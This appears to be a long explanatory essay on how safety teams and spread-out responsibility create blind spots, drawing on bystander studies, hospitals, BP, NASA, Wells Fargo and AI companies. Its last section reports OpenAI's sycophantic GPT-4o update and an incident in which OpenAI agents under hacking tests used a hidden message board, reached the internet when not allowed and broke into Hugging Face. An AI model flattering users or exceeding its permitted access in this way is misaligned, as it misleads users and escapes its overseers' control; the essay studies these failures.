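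A count of publications is also a poor guide to what companies do internally. The researchers left out system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's testing and risks. A search for "persuasion" also misses papers that use the word "influence" instead. Google DeepMind has published less in recent years, possibly to protect its competitive position, and a company that tracked its users' emotional dependence would have legal and commercial reasons to keep the results private. A low count may therefore mean either that nobody studied a problem or that a company studied it without publishing the results. Published research doesn't guarantee protection either. Anthropic had already published research on flattery when OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025.

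### When is a narrow brief the right choice?

There is a good reason to keep briefs narrow, since nobody can test deeply for everything. The crowdworkers in the 2024 review had broad briefs and little time, and they mostly reported harms that were easy to find. Subject experts, who had more time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge and patience, and a team that also had to check for gender stereotypes and bad medical advice would do it worse. Microsoft's red team also deliberately skips some tests. For example, a small model that knows little chemistry may not need testing for chemical weapons.

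This defence works if the company has good reason to think the chosen danger matters and someone else is looking at the other dangers. The security engineers' two-week brief for the homework chatbot would be sensible if a school counselor had a different brief and more time, and someone kept a list of what neither of them covered. The defence fails when the company announces at launch that a red team has tested the chatbot, and everyone assumes the test covered whatever they are worried about.

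Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-teaming reports identify the major risks that the team knowingly did not test. That would take little effort, but a team can list only the omissions it knows about. To discover others, a company needs some people who are free to choose what to test and have enough time to get past the harms that are easy to find. None of the six exercises in the 2024 review gave a crowd of ordinary people both that freedom and enough time.

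## Do other staff stop looking once a safety team exists?

Making one team responsible for safety might narrow a company's view in four ways, one of which is that other staff become less watchful, as when cooks stop reading labels once there is a food-safety office. If that happens, the company may notice less in total than it did before it hired a safety team.

The claim is about a total, so it can be false even if every cook becomes less careful. In the earlier example, five cooks check independently, each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a bad label, and together they catch about 97 percent. If the company then hires an inspector who catches 90 percent of bad labels, each cook's chance would have to fall below about 21 percent before the company was worse off. But if there is another danger the inspector never checks for, any loss of attention among the cooks makes the company more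 likely to miss it. So if safety teams do make other people careless, most of the harm should come from dangers the team doesn't cover.

Direct evidence from inside companies is scarce. Most of the evidence below comes from psychology laboratories, city streets and hospital wards, none of which is much like an AI company.

### Who reports a seizure?

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students at New York University to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

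| Other bystanders she believed were listening | Students | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from Darley and Latané, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one bystander helps and n is the number of bystanders. Each student was much less likely to act if she thought four others were listening, but the victim's chance of getting help by that point hardly changed because more people might help. He would have waited longer, though, since about half of the lone bystanders had reported the seizure after 45 seconds, while nobody in the largest group had.

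The students who did nothing had noticed the seizure. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. The experiment is therefore mainly about people failing to escalate a problem they have noticed, which isn't a blind spot in the strict sense.

In one variation, the other bystander said he was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, which is the closest the experiment came to including a specialist. All five students in this group reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average. His presence should have slowed them down if people leave emergencies to experts, but five students are far too few to settle whether they do, and Darley and Latané found no detectable effect either way.

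### Does the effect hold when the danger is obvious?

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, perhaps because they recognize dangerous emergencies faster and with more certainty.

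An earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, shows how large the difference can be. Participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was a large brute, 44 percent of those who were alone and 40 percent of those who had company went to help.

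Real fights fit this pattern. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 91 percent of the time, and each additional bystander raised the odds of someone helping by about 10 percent. But of the 16 bystanders at the average scene, fewer than four intervened.

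The bystander effect is weaker in clear emergencies such as street fights, which are loud and let everyone see what everyone else is doing. The signs a safety team exists to catch are often subtler, such as a slightly different label on a tub of sauce or a test score that is a little too good. People tend to be unsure what such signs mean and can't tell whether a colleague has already dealt with them, so the weaker effect in clear emergencies offers limited reassurance to a company that wants early warnings.

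### When everyone knows, who tells the boss?

The students in the seizure experiment shared responsibility equally, as employees do in a company that has told them safety is everyone's job. The bystander effect is therefore at least as much of a problem for the distributed model as for the centralized one. A company could even appoint a safety team to prevent it, since the team's members can't assume the job belongs to someone else.

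The best workplace evidence is about problems that several employees already know about. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. When more colleagues knew about a problem, each employee was less willing to raise it with management. The researchers found the same in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, even after allowing for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would help.

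Hussain, Shu and colleagues argue in *The voice bystander effect* (2019) that people are especially likely to stay silent when their colleagues have good relationships with managers. This is relevant to safety teams, whose members usually have better access to senior managers than an ordinary engineer does. An engineer who assumes the safety team already knows about a problem has a good excuse to say nothing. But Hussain and colleagues studied teams of peers, and an engineer might also find it easier to tell a safety specialist than to tell her boss.

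An experiment at Meta suggests a simple remedy, which is to assign one person as well as a team. Meta's programmers sometimes send a code change to a whole team for review without naming anyone. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment that randomly divided 12,500 programmers into two groups. One group could send changes to a team as before. For the other, software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Naming one person reduced the bystander effect.

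The researchers mainly measured how long changes spent in review, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reviewers found more mistakes. It does suggest that a safety team can suffer from the problem it was meant to solve. If six specialists share an inbox for warnings, each may leave a difficult message for the others.

### Do two nurses catch more than one?

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. This resembles relying on a safety team more closely than a seizure does, because it can show whether people check less carefully when they know someone else will check too.

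*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors. Pairs, in which each nurse was supposed to check separately, caught 77.7 percent. If the two checks had been fully independent and equally careful, a pair should have caught about 89 percent (1 − 0.337²), so adding a second nurse produced roughly half the expected improvement.

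| | Checking alone | Checking in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Only the experienced nurses gained from working in pairs. Newer nurses did worse in pairs, though that drop could easily be chance. But newer nurses also caught 26 percent more errors when working alone than when working as the first of two checkers. This is the cleanest evidence for the claim, because it concerns noticing errors and not just speaking up about them, and because a first checker is in a similar position to an engineer whose work will go to a safety team for review. Pairs still did better overall, so the trial supports the idea that a second check makes some people less careful, but not the idea that it makes the whole system worse.

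When hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose, that check is often not independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) covers 5,140 doses that observers watched nurses give in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1 percent) got an independent one. For most of the rest, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. These double checks had no significant link with fewer errors. Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of the doses, and those doses had fewer errors. Nurses may have asked for a check when they most needed one, or more careful nurses may have asked more often.

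*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, calls such checks "performative at best." One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today."

Other studies have found fewer errors when a second person checks the work. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, though the researchers doubted that the small difference mattered to patients. ACEP Now's *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports on a randomized trial in which regular cross-checks between emergency doctors reduced medical errors. Emergency patients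 commonly have only one doctor, who must decide quickly and with incomplete information, so a second doctor may help more there than a second nurse does with a routine dose.

### Can more guards mean less security?

American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains two of the reasons. In "social shirking," each guard relies on the others to make up for any lapses. In "overcompensation," people take more risks because they feel better protected.

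Overcompensation may matter more than shirking for a company with a safety team. An engineer can stay as alert as before and still propose a bolder design, assuming the team will stop it if it is too dangerous. Downer suggests that something similar happened before the Challenger disaster. NASA knew that the booster seals were unreliable, but each seal had a backup, and officials thought it very unlikely that both would fail.

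Sagan illustrated shirking with a calculation in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on how much guards shirk, and that the result depended heavily on the amount assumed. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives, calculated with the same formula as for the seizure experiment.

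| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column implies that six guards would be useless, which is hard to believe, since many nuclear sites employ far more than six. Under Bunn's assumptions, the first few extra guards help a lot. If each newcomer makes every guard 15 percent less effective, the force is most effective with five guards and slowly gets worse as more are added, but its effectiveness never collapses. If the loss is only 5 percent, the force stays close to fully effective as it grows. Guards might also encourage one another. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack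 because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a larger force would be more willing to stay and fight.

Bunn also points out that Sagan never recommends against hiring more guards. Sagan's argument shows that an extra layer of protection can make things worse, but not that it usually does. The argument also applies imperfectly to safety teams, because guards on the same shift do nearly the same job, while a safety specialist may look for things an engineer would never have looked for anyway.

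### Whose job do AI engineers think harm is?

AI engineers can also leave safety concerns to people outside a safety team. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about systems built from components that many people work on. They found that people took responsibility only for the components they controlled, which could lead them to ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Suppose that one company sells a speech-recognition model and another builds it into a phone line for patients. Each company may assume that the other is responsible for testing it on people with strong accents.

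Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. They thought of harm mostly as physical injury. One developer, who worked on AI for healthcare, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. The interviews predate today's chatbots, whose developers may have learned to think about other kinds of harm.

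More recent papers describe the same problem in terms of who is held responsible after a harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that spreading development over several teams and companies creates a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) makes a similar argument about roles and teams inside one organization. People who never expect to answer for a harm have less reason to look for it, but this is an inference, and neither paper measured it.

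This evidence is a stronger argument against spreading responsibility widely than against having a safety team. The engineers and developers in the two interview studies relied on users or on people elsewhere in the supply chain, and they might have done so whether or not their employer had safety specialists. Waldman's interviews on privacy come closer to showing that staff stop looking once a specialist team exists. The Google manager who said the team could go ahead because "privacy checked the boxes" treated a specialist's approval as settling the question. But reliance on specialists can't explain why the engineers who had never met anyone from a privacy department were inattentive too.

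If engineers leave warnings to specialists, a few people take on most of the personal risk of speaking up. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An engineer who stays quiet because she expects the safety team to object may not know that its members are also staying quiet.

### How could a company find out?

Experiments have shown that people are slower to report a problem when they think others could report it, and that some people check less carefully when a colleague will check after them. A safety team may have the same effect on the engineers around it, but that is an inference. There is little support for the stronger claim that the company then notices less overall. In the nurse trial, the closest comparison here, two checkers caught more than one did. There is also some evidence that specialists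 make other people more active. In the study of 708 workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, employers that put someone in charge of diversity also got better results from their other diversity programs.

A company could test this claim by measuring how closely other staff watch for problems before and after it creates a safety team. The number of warnings from staff would be a poor measure. A new team makes reporting easier, so warnings could rise even if staff were paying less attention. Warnings could also fall because the team had fixed the problems.

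Planted hazards would work better, as they did with the nurses. The lunch company could put harmless, mislabelled tubs in its kitchens for a few months before the food-safety office opens and for a year afterwards. It could open the office to twenty kitchens first and use the other twenty as a comparison. An AI company could do the same with suspicious test results or faulty code, as long as nothing planted could reach a customer. Either company would need to ask staff who didn't report a planted hazard whether they had seen it, because noticing a hazard and keeping quiet is a different problem from not looking.

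Some of the hazards should be outside the new team's remit, such as a loose shelf in a kitchen where inspectors check only food. If cooks there start missing loose shelves after the inspectors arrive, while cooks in the twenty kitchens without inspectors still report them, the new team has probably made the first group less watchful.

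## What goes unnoticed when responsibility is spread out?

A company that worries about cooks relying on the food-safety office could close the office and give each kitchen its own inspector. Suppose each inspector answers to the kitchen manager, who earns a bonus for serving every lunch on time. An inspector who wants to throw out forty trays of rice at eleven o'clock has to persuade that manager, and after losing a few of these arguments may start recording doubtful rice as acceptable. If eight kitchens each get one bad delivery of chicken from the same supplier, and each inspector sends it back and logs an isolated problem, the pattern can go unnoticed.

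The rice inspector lacks independence, and having a different boss might help. Even if the chicken inspectors were all fearless, they could still miss the pattern because nobody reads all eight logs. Companies that spread out responsibility for safety can have both problems, and writers on accidents often call both "decentralization."

### Hopkins on structure and culture

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who attributes the Texas City explosion to decentralization, thinks that a company's structure largely produces its culture, the shared habits and values that people often blame for disasters. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, his book *Organising for Safety* compares organization charts from the time of a disaster with those the companies adopted afterwards. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that workshops for frontline staff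 draw attention away from the leaders who could change things. He wants companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to set how people work.

Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, explain how a plant's reporting lines can weaken safety warnings. When an engineer who reports to the plant manager proposes a safer but more expensive practice, the manager immediately weighs it against output and cost, and no senior engineer outside the plant judges it on its technical merits. The safety manager also reports to the plant manager, who sets the safety manager's goals and grades the results. Because of this, and because they want their boss's approval, safety managers are tempted to call a risk moderate when it is serious enough to halt production.

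The temptation to soften an assessment to suit the boss can create a blind spot. Managers who overrule a warning at least know about the danger, but if a specialist has already softened the warning, everyone further up sees only a moderate risk.

### BP's reporting lines before 2005

Brady, a forensic engineer, traces the reporting lines at Texas City in an opinion piece that draws on Hopkins. The refinery's process safety manager understood the risk of an explosion but reported to a health, safety and environment manager who did not understand process safety and had little interest in learning about it. Personal safety was the only safety measure in that manager's incentive scheme. The site leader, who was responsible for everything from safety to profit, also seems to have known very little about process safety.

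BP's head office had a vice president for health, safety and environment, whose staff wrote standards for all of BP's sites but did not check whether the refinery met them. The process safety manager had co-written the 2004 article on Grangemouth but had no formal way to raise its points with the vice president, because no reporting line connected them.

BP's head office watched costs much more closely than process safety. It treated each site as a separate business and checked that it met its cost-cutting targets. Hopkins suggests that you can tell what matters to a company from what it centralizes. McDonald's, for example, centralizes quality control because it wants customers to have the same experience everywhere. BP centralized control of financial performance and left process safety to the sites.

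Reporting lines help explain why a process safety engineer's warning carried so little weight at BP, and why nobody at head office was responsible for following it up. They explain less of BP's failure to act, since audits and other warnings about Texas City did reach executives in London.

### Three decisions at an oil and gas company

Monteiro and colleagues looked for the same problem at an unnamed oil and gas company, where they observed meetings, interviewed staff and read documents in 2016 and 2017. Each group of production sites had a safety manager who answered to the group's general manager. The safety manager also had a "dotted line" to the corporate safety department, for information and advice only. At about the same time, the company reorganized human resources so that local human resources managers answered to a human resources boss at head office. By Hopkins's test, human resources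 mattered more to this company than safety did.

The corporate safety department had only one process safety expert doing technical work, and that person had an impossible workload. A separate process safety division also gave advice, so local managers who disliked one expert's answer could ask the other. The experts had to meet informally to avoid contradicting each other.

One of the three decisions concerned a safety system that pumps a fluid to protect the plant in an emergency. Facility A had two pumps and needed one, while Facility B had three and needed two. Each facility then lost one pump to repairs. The company required a risk analysis for any "change" that affected risk. Staff at A decided that losing the spare pump was a change, analyzed the risk and paid for an expensive temporary supply. Staff at B filled in the forms, reasoned that two pumps were enough and carried on for almost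 two months with no extra protection. The regulator inspected both facilities, found the difference and shut B down.

Monteiro and colleagues did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but a simple example suggests it was B. Suppose each pump independently fails to start one time in 20. With one pump left, A's system would fail 5 percent of the time. B needed both of its remaining pumps, so its system would fail 9.75 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²). With all three pumps available, B's system would have failed about 0.7 percent of the time. On these assumptions, B's risk had risen roughly thirteenfold without its staff recording any change.

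The next decision ended in a fire. Crews at onshore oil wells used a vessel to separate gas from the liquid that came up, then burned the gas in a flare. The company had required this only for wells with a lot of gas, so its contract supplied only a few flares. When engineers at head office extended the requirement to every well, local managers did not revise the contract. Instead, they had their own team assess the risk of releasing the gas into the air, then approved the release at a well with so much gas that even the old standard would have required a flare. The only safeguard was a person with a portable gas detector, who was to stop work if the gas came close to igniting.

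Nobody monitored the gas that day. It caught fire two hours after work began and severely injured two operators. Local managers had approved three similar exceptions within two months without consulting the engineers who wrote the standard.

The last case turned out better. Before shutting a plant for maintenance, crews removed, cleaned and replaced the bolts on pipe joints one at a time while the pipes were still under pressure. This saved time but could cause a leak. The company had based its procedure on an American engineering standard but left out important requirements. The corporate safety expert found the problem while leading a study of weaknesses in maintenance that two senior production managers had requested. The managers suspended the practice at once, although this delayed maintenance already under way and cost a lot of money.

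The bolting case is weak evidence against decentralization, because a technical division serving all the production sites wrote the faulty procedure. The local safety managers didn't question it, but neither did anyone else until senior managers asked for bad news. If nobody checks a central department's work, its mistakes can affect every site at once.

Monteiro and colleagues chose this company because its safety work was decentralized, then collected examples of the harm this did, with no centralized company for comparison. Hopkins was also helping to test his own theory. The evidence is qualitative, so it can't show whether companies that give safety specialists more influence have fewer accidents.

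Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that corporate specialists with more prestige or expertise can sway local managers whatever their formal position. This probably matters in construction too, where safety professionals typically have little formal authority and have to persuade line managers, according to RMIT's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry*. A respected expert may be effective without a better formal position, but the company loses that influence when the expert retires.

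### Who was checking the space shuttle?

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA's headquarters set safety policy and left each program's managers to carry it out. The programs bought safety services from NASA's centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got, and safety staff depended on money from the people they were checking. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, investigators had told NASA to create an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but did not centralize the funding, even after government auditors warned in 1990 that the funding arrangement made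 safety staff dependent on the programs.

At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief held four roles that spanned the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He advised the program on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, so he was responsible for independently assessing his own work.

The shuttle program also had no one who could see all of its risks. In 2001 it stopped requiring Boeing, which analyzed its hazards, to consider the shuttle as a whole. Boeing looked at each subsystem separately, and no person or office in the program's management was responsible for combining the results. This made a danger like foam easy to miss, because foam came off one part of the shuttle and damaged another.

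People did notice the foam strike on Columbia, which was visible in launch video. The engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had the expertise to study it, but their assignment was vague and they had little direct contact with the mission's managers. The engineers wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but the managers decided pictures weren't needed. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem to fix after landing. Like "customer convenience" at GM, that label made an urgent investigation seem unnecessary. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a news article on the findings, reports eight "missed opportunities" during the 16-day flight.

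The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also saw risks in centralization. It described the program's operations as highly centralized, with detailed rules for launches and flights, and found that central direction could stifle independent analysis like the debris team's. It wanted NASA to be able to work in a centralized or decentralized way, depending on the situation.

The Board also recommended that an independent technical authority control engineering requirements and any exceptions to them, as in the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. The Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But the Board chose the Navy because of its success, and the Navy also had relentless training and leaders who encouraged dissent, so it is hard to tell how much its structure contributed.

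### A thousand firings a year

Employees in Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, were under pressure to meet sales goals and opened accounts that customers had not authorized. From January 2011 to early March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

Wells Fargo told its divisions to "run it like you own it," and they had their own risk and human resources staff. The Community Bank's risk officer reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the corporate risk department. The board's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that many people outside the division still knew part of what was happening.

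| Who | What they knew | Why it didn't lead to a wider inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigators | In 2004, one of their managers reported that staff felt they could not meet sales goals without cheating | The report reached the chief auditor and others, but the investigation found no evidence that they escalated it |
| Human resources | Records of firings, complaints and staff turnover | Nobody combined the records |
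| Employment lawyers | The scope and causes of the misconduct | The law department concentrated on individual legal problems |
| Auditors | Allegations were increasing | They judged the controls effective because the bank caught and fired offenders |
| Chief operational risk officer | The bank fired about 1,000 people a year for sales violations | She thought the number was low and the issue belonged to others |
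| Chief risk officer | Managers complained of sales pressure in 2012 | He could question the division but could not order changes |

A department can do its job and still miss the problem, as the auditors did. They were testing whether the bank detected misconduct, so they saw a firing as evidence that the controls worked. They also approved the Community Bank's pay plans mainly by reading the documents, without asking branch staff how the plans affected them.

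The Community Bank's own figures contained another clue. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to less than 80 percent in 2012. Customers can leave an account empty for many reasons, including that they never asked for it. The division's leaders accepted low-quality accounts as a cost of a strong sales operation and gave too little thought to whether some were unauthorized. Staff in the control departments often defined "customer harm" as fees and other financial losses, which excluded unwanted accounts that cost the customer nothing.

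Wells Fargo's problem was partly that managers hid information. When a regional leader spoke to the chief risk officer about sales goals, Tolstedt told the leader not to talk to him anymore. Tolstedt and the division's risk officer also kept the number of firings from the board. In May 2015, directors heard that the bank had fired 230 employees. They learned of the 5,300 firings in September 2016, from settlements with regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney.

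Other departments did not take up the findings of the 2004 report, and concealment doesn't explain why. The internal investigators seem to have worked independently of the divisions, without pressure to ignore misconduct, and one of their managers had recommended reducing or dropping the sales goals. So at least one specialist team was independent and understood the cause.

The directors concluded that a strong central risk function works best. In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions to the corporate risk department. Managers had credited the decentralized approach with helping the bank through the 2008 financial crisis, so their earlier confidence is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the new arrangement too.

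The directors also had a stake in the explanation, since the four who led the investigation included the chair of the board's Risk Committee, according to a California State Assembly document. Blaming a structure that kept facts from the board is more comfortable for directors than concluding that they didn't ask enough questions, though they did admit to some mistakes. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors had failed to get at the root causes. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so her side is missing.

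### Would a different boss have helped?

If BP had made its process safety manager at the Texas City refinery report to a process safety expert at head office, and changed nothing else, the manager's warnings would have reached someone who understood them and did not depend on the refinery's profits. Since the refinery already had a specialist who recognized the danger, this suggests that its main structural problem was a lack of independence.

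Changing who the safety manager reported to would probably have helped less at Facility B. Its operating staff believed nothing had changed, so they had no warning to suppress. They needed someone with more expertise to examine the decision, or at least to notice that Facility A had made the opposite decision. At Wells Fargo, greater independence would have helped the Community Bank's risk officer challenge Tolstedt, but it wouldn't have combined the records in human resources. NASA needed both changes, because its safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and nobody was responsible for the combined risk.

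The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is a clearer example of what a company can miss when it spreads out responsibility. Investigators quoted by Monteiro and colleagues found that TEPCO, which owned the plant, had never put a severe nuclear accident on its central list of risks. TEPCO explained that a department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety. Central managers therefore reviewed the company's risks without considering the worst one.

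Putting one team in charge of safety doesn't automatically make its specialists independent. A single food-safety office could see all eight bad deliveries of chicken, but if it answered to the head of operations, it would still face pressure to approve the rice. Independent inspectors in each kitchen could reject the rice, though they might miss the pattern in the chicken. Hopkins's argument that specialists need a boss outside production is therefore stronger than the case for making one team responsible for finding every risk.

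### The case against safety bureaucracy

Other safety researchers think central control is more often the problem. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that safety organizations and the safety profession are part of the reason progress on safety has stalled. They criticize several "myths," including the ideas that compliance is the key to safety and that investigators can find an accident's root causes. Dekker belongs to the resilience engineering school, which Haavik (2021) describes in *Debates and politics in safety science* as one of the most recent in the field.

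On his website, Sidney Dekker argues that tighter safety bureaucracy deprives companies of the human insight that could show where the next accident may happen. He told Risk21, a consultancy, that bureaucracies simplify what they measure, standardize their responses and centralize authority, which makes them bad at dealing with anything new. He wants "safety anarchists" who trust people more than process and share experience directly with one another, though he doesn't mean chaos or an absence of leaders.

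If Dekker is right, a central safety team's paperwork can create blind spots. Suppose a food-safety office gives cooks a form with boxes for temperature, cleanliness and expiry dates. If a cook notices that a new refrigerator smells odd, the form has no box for it, and if managers judge her by the completed form, she has little reason to mention it.

In *Safety Anarchism, Safety-II and Major Accident Risk*, Hopkins replies that Dekker's anarchism is irrelevant to managing the risk of major accidents and may even be dangerous. He says the same of Safety-II, Erik Hollnagel's approach, which studies how people adapt to make everyday work go well. In an IChemE interview about the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, Hopkins said that changing workers' attitudes can reduce personal injuries, but that preventing major accidents means keeping dangerous substances under control,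 which takes rigorous adherence to a plant's safety case.

The distinction helps explain why there is evidence for both sides. Workers learn a lot about problems that happen often, and a distant office that ignores these workers will miss problems. But they may never have worked at a site where a rare disaster happened, and the absence of accidents can mislead them. At the oil wells, local managers had approved several exceptions for the flare before two people were hurt. A central organization can also take false comfort from experience, as NASA did from 22 years of foam strikes.

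Decentralized companies can be bureaucratic too. Staff at Facility B were free to decide for themselves, as Dekker might recommend, but they treated the question about their pumps as a form to fill in. With more authority, head office might have caught the error, as Hopkins would expect, but only if someone there had looked at the pumps rather than the form. Monteiro and colleagues complained of a "tick-box mentality" at the site.

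The bolting study avoided some of this trouble. The managers who commissioned it wanted it to look for weaknesses rather than prove compliance, and they explained this to local managers beforehand. This allowed the expert who led it to discuss problems without making anyone feel undermined, and to take the most serious one directly to people with the authority to stop the work.

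## What have AI companies missed, and was their structure to blame?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two of its failures. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, and in July 2026 its models broke into another company, Hugging Face. Some employees saw signs of trouble before each failure, but the process of noticing a danger and acting on it broke down at a different step each time.

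### Why did OpenAI release a flattering chatbot?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

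Staff had checked the update in four main ways before its full release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
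| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style but did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

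The testers' unease did reach the people deciding on the release. They weighed it against good test scores and favorable data from users and went ahead. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call." So the company partly failed to recognize the problem and partly made a bad decision about a vague warning. Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the user trial more weight than the experts' judgment (Willison, 2025).

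OpenAI understandably went with the numbers, since "slightly off" gives a manager nothing to measure or fix. But user ratings were an especially poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train it, and a model trained partly to win approval will tend to get good ratings. Averages can also hide serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people try a chatbot and 6,000 prefer it to the old one, but it encourages 20 of the 10,000 to stop taking their medication. The trial will look like a success, and some of those 20 may have clicked thumbs-up.

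The company's structure explains part of this. The safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a chatbot that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with him. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed a model's general behavior less formally than the safety risks it tracked. Hands-on testing by experienced model designers revealed more than the safety tests, but the designers' impressions counted for less. Still, the final decision depended on how seriously leaders took a hunch, and leaders in a differently organized company could have made the same mistake.

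OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a release, even when users liked the model and the evidence against it was only qualitative. That promise could help with problems the sycophancy tests would miss, including ones nobody has identified yet, but only if leaders keep it when the metrics look good, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

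### Who saw the signs before the Hugging Face break-in?

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested in an isolated environment on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves.

Nearly everything known about what employees noticed and decided comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). No outside investigator has published an examination of the decisions in May and June.

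| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Where the warning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI reports no action | Recognition or escalation |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Recognition or action |
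| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took it offline and fixed the known flaws, and testing resumed on July 7 | Recognition |
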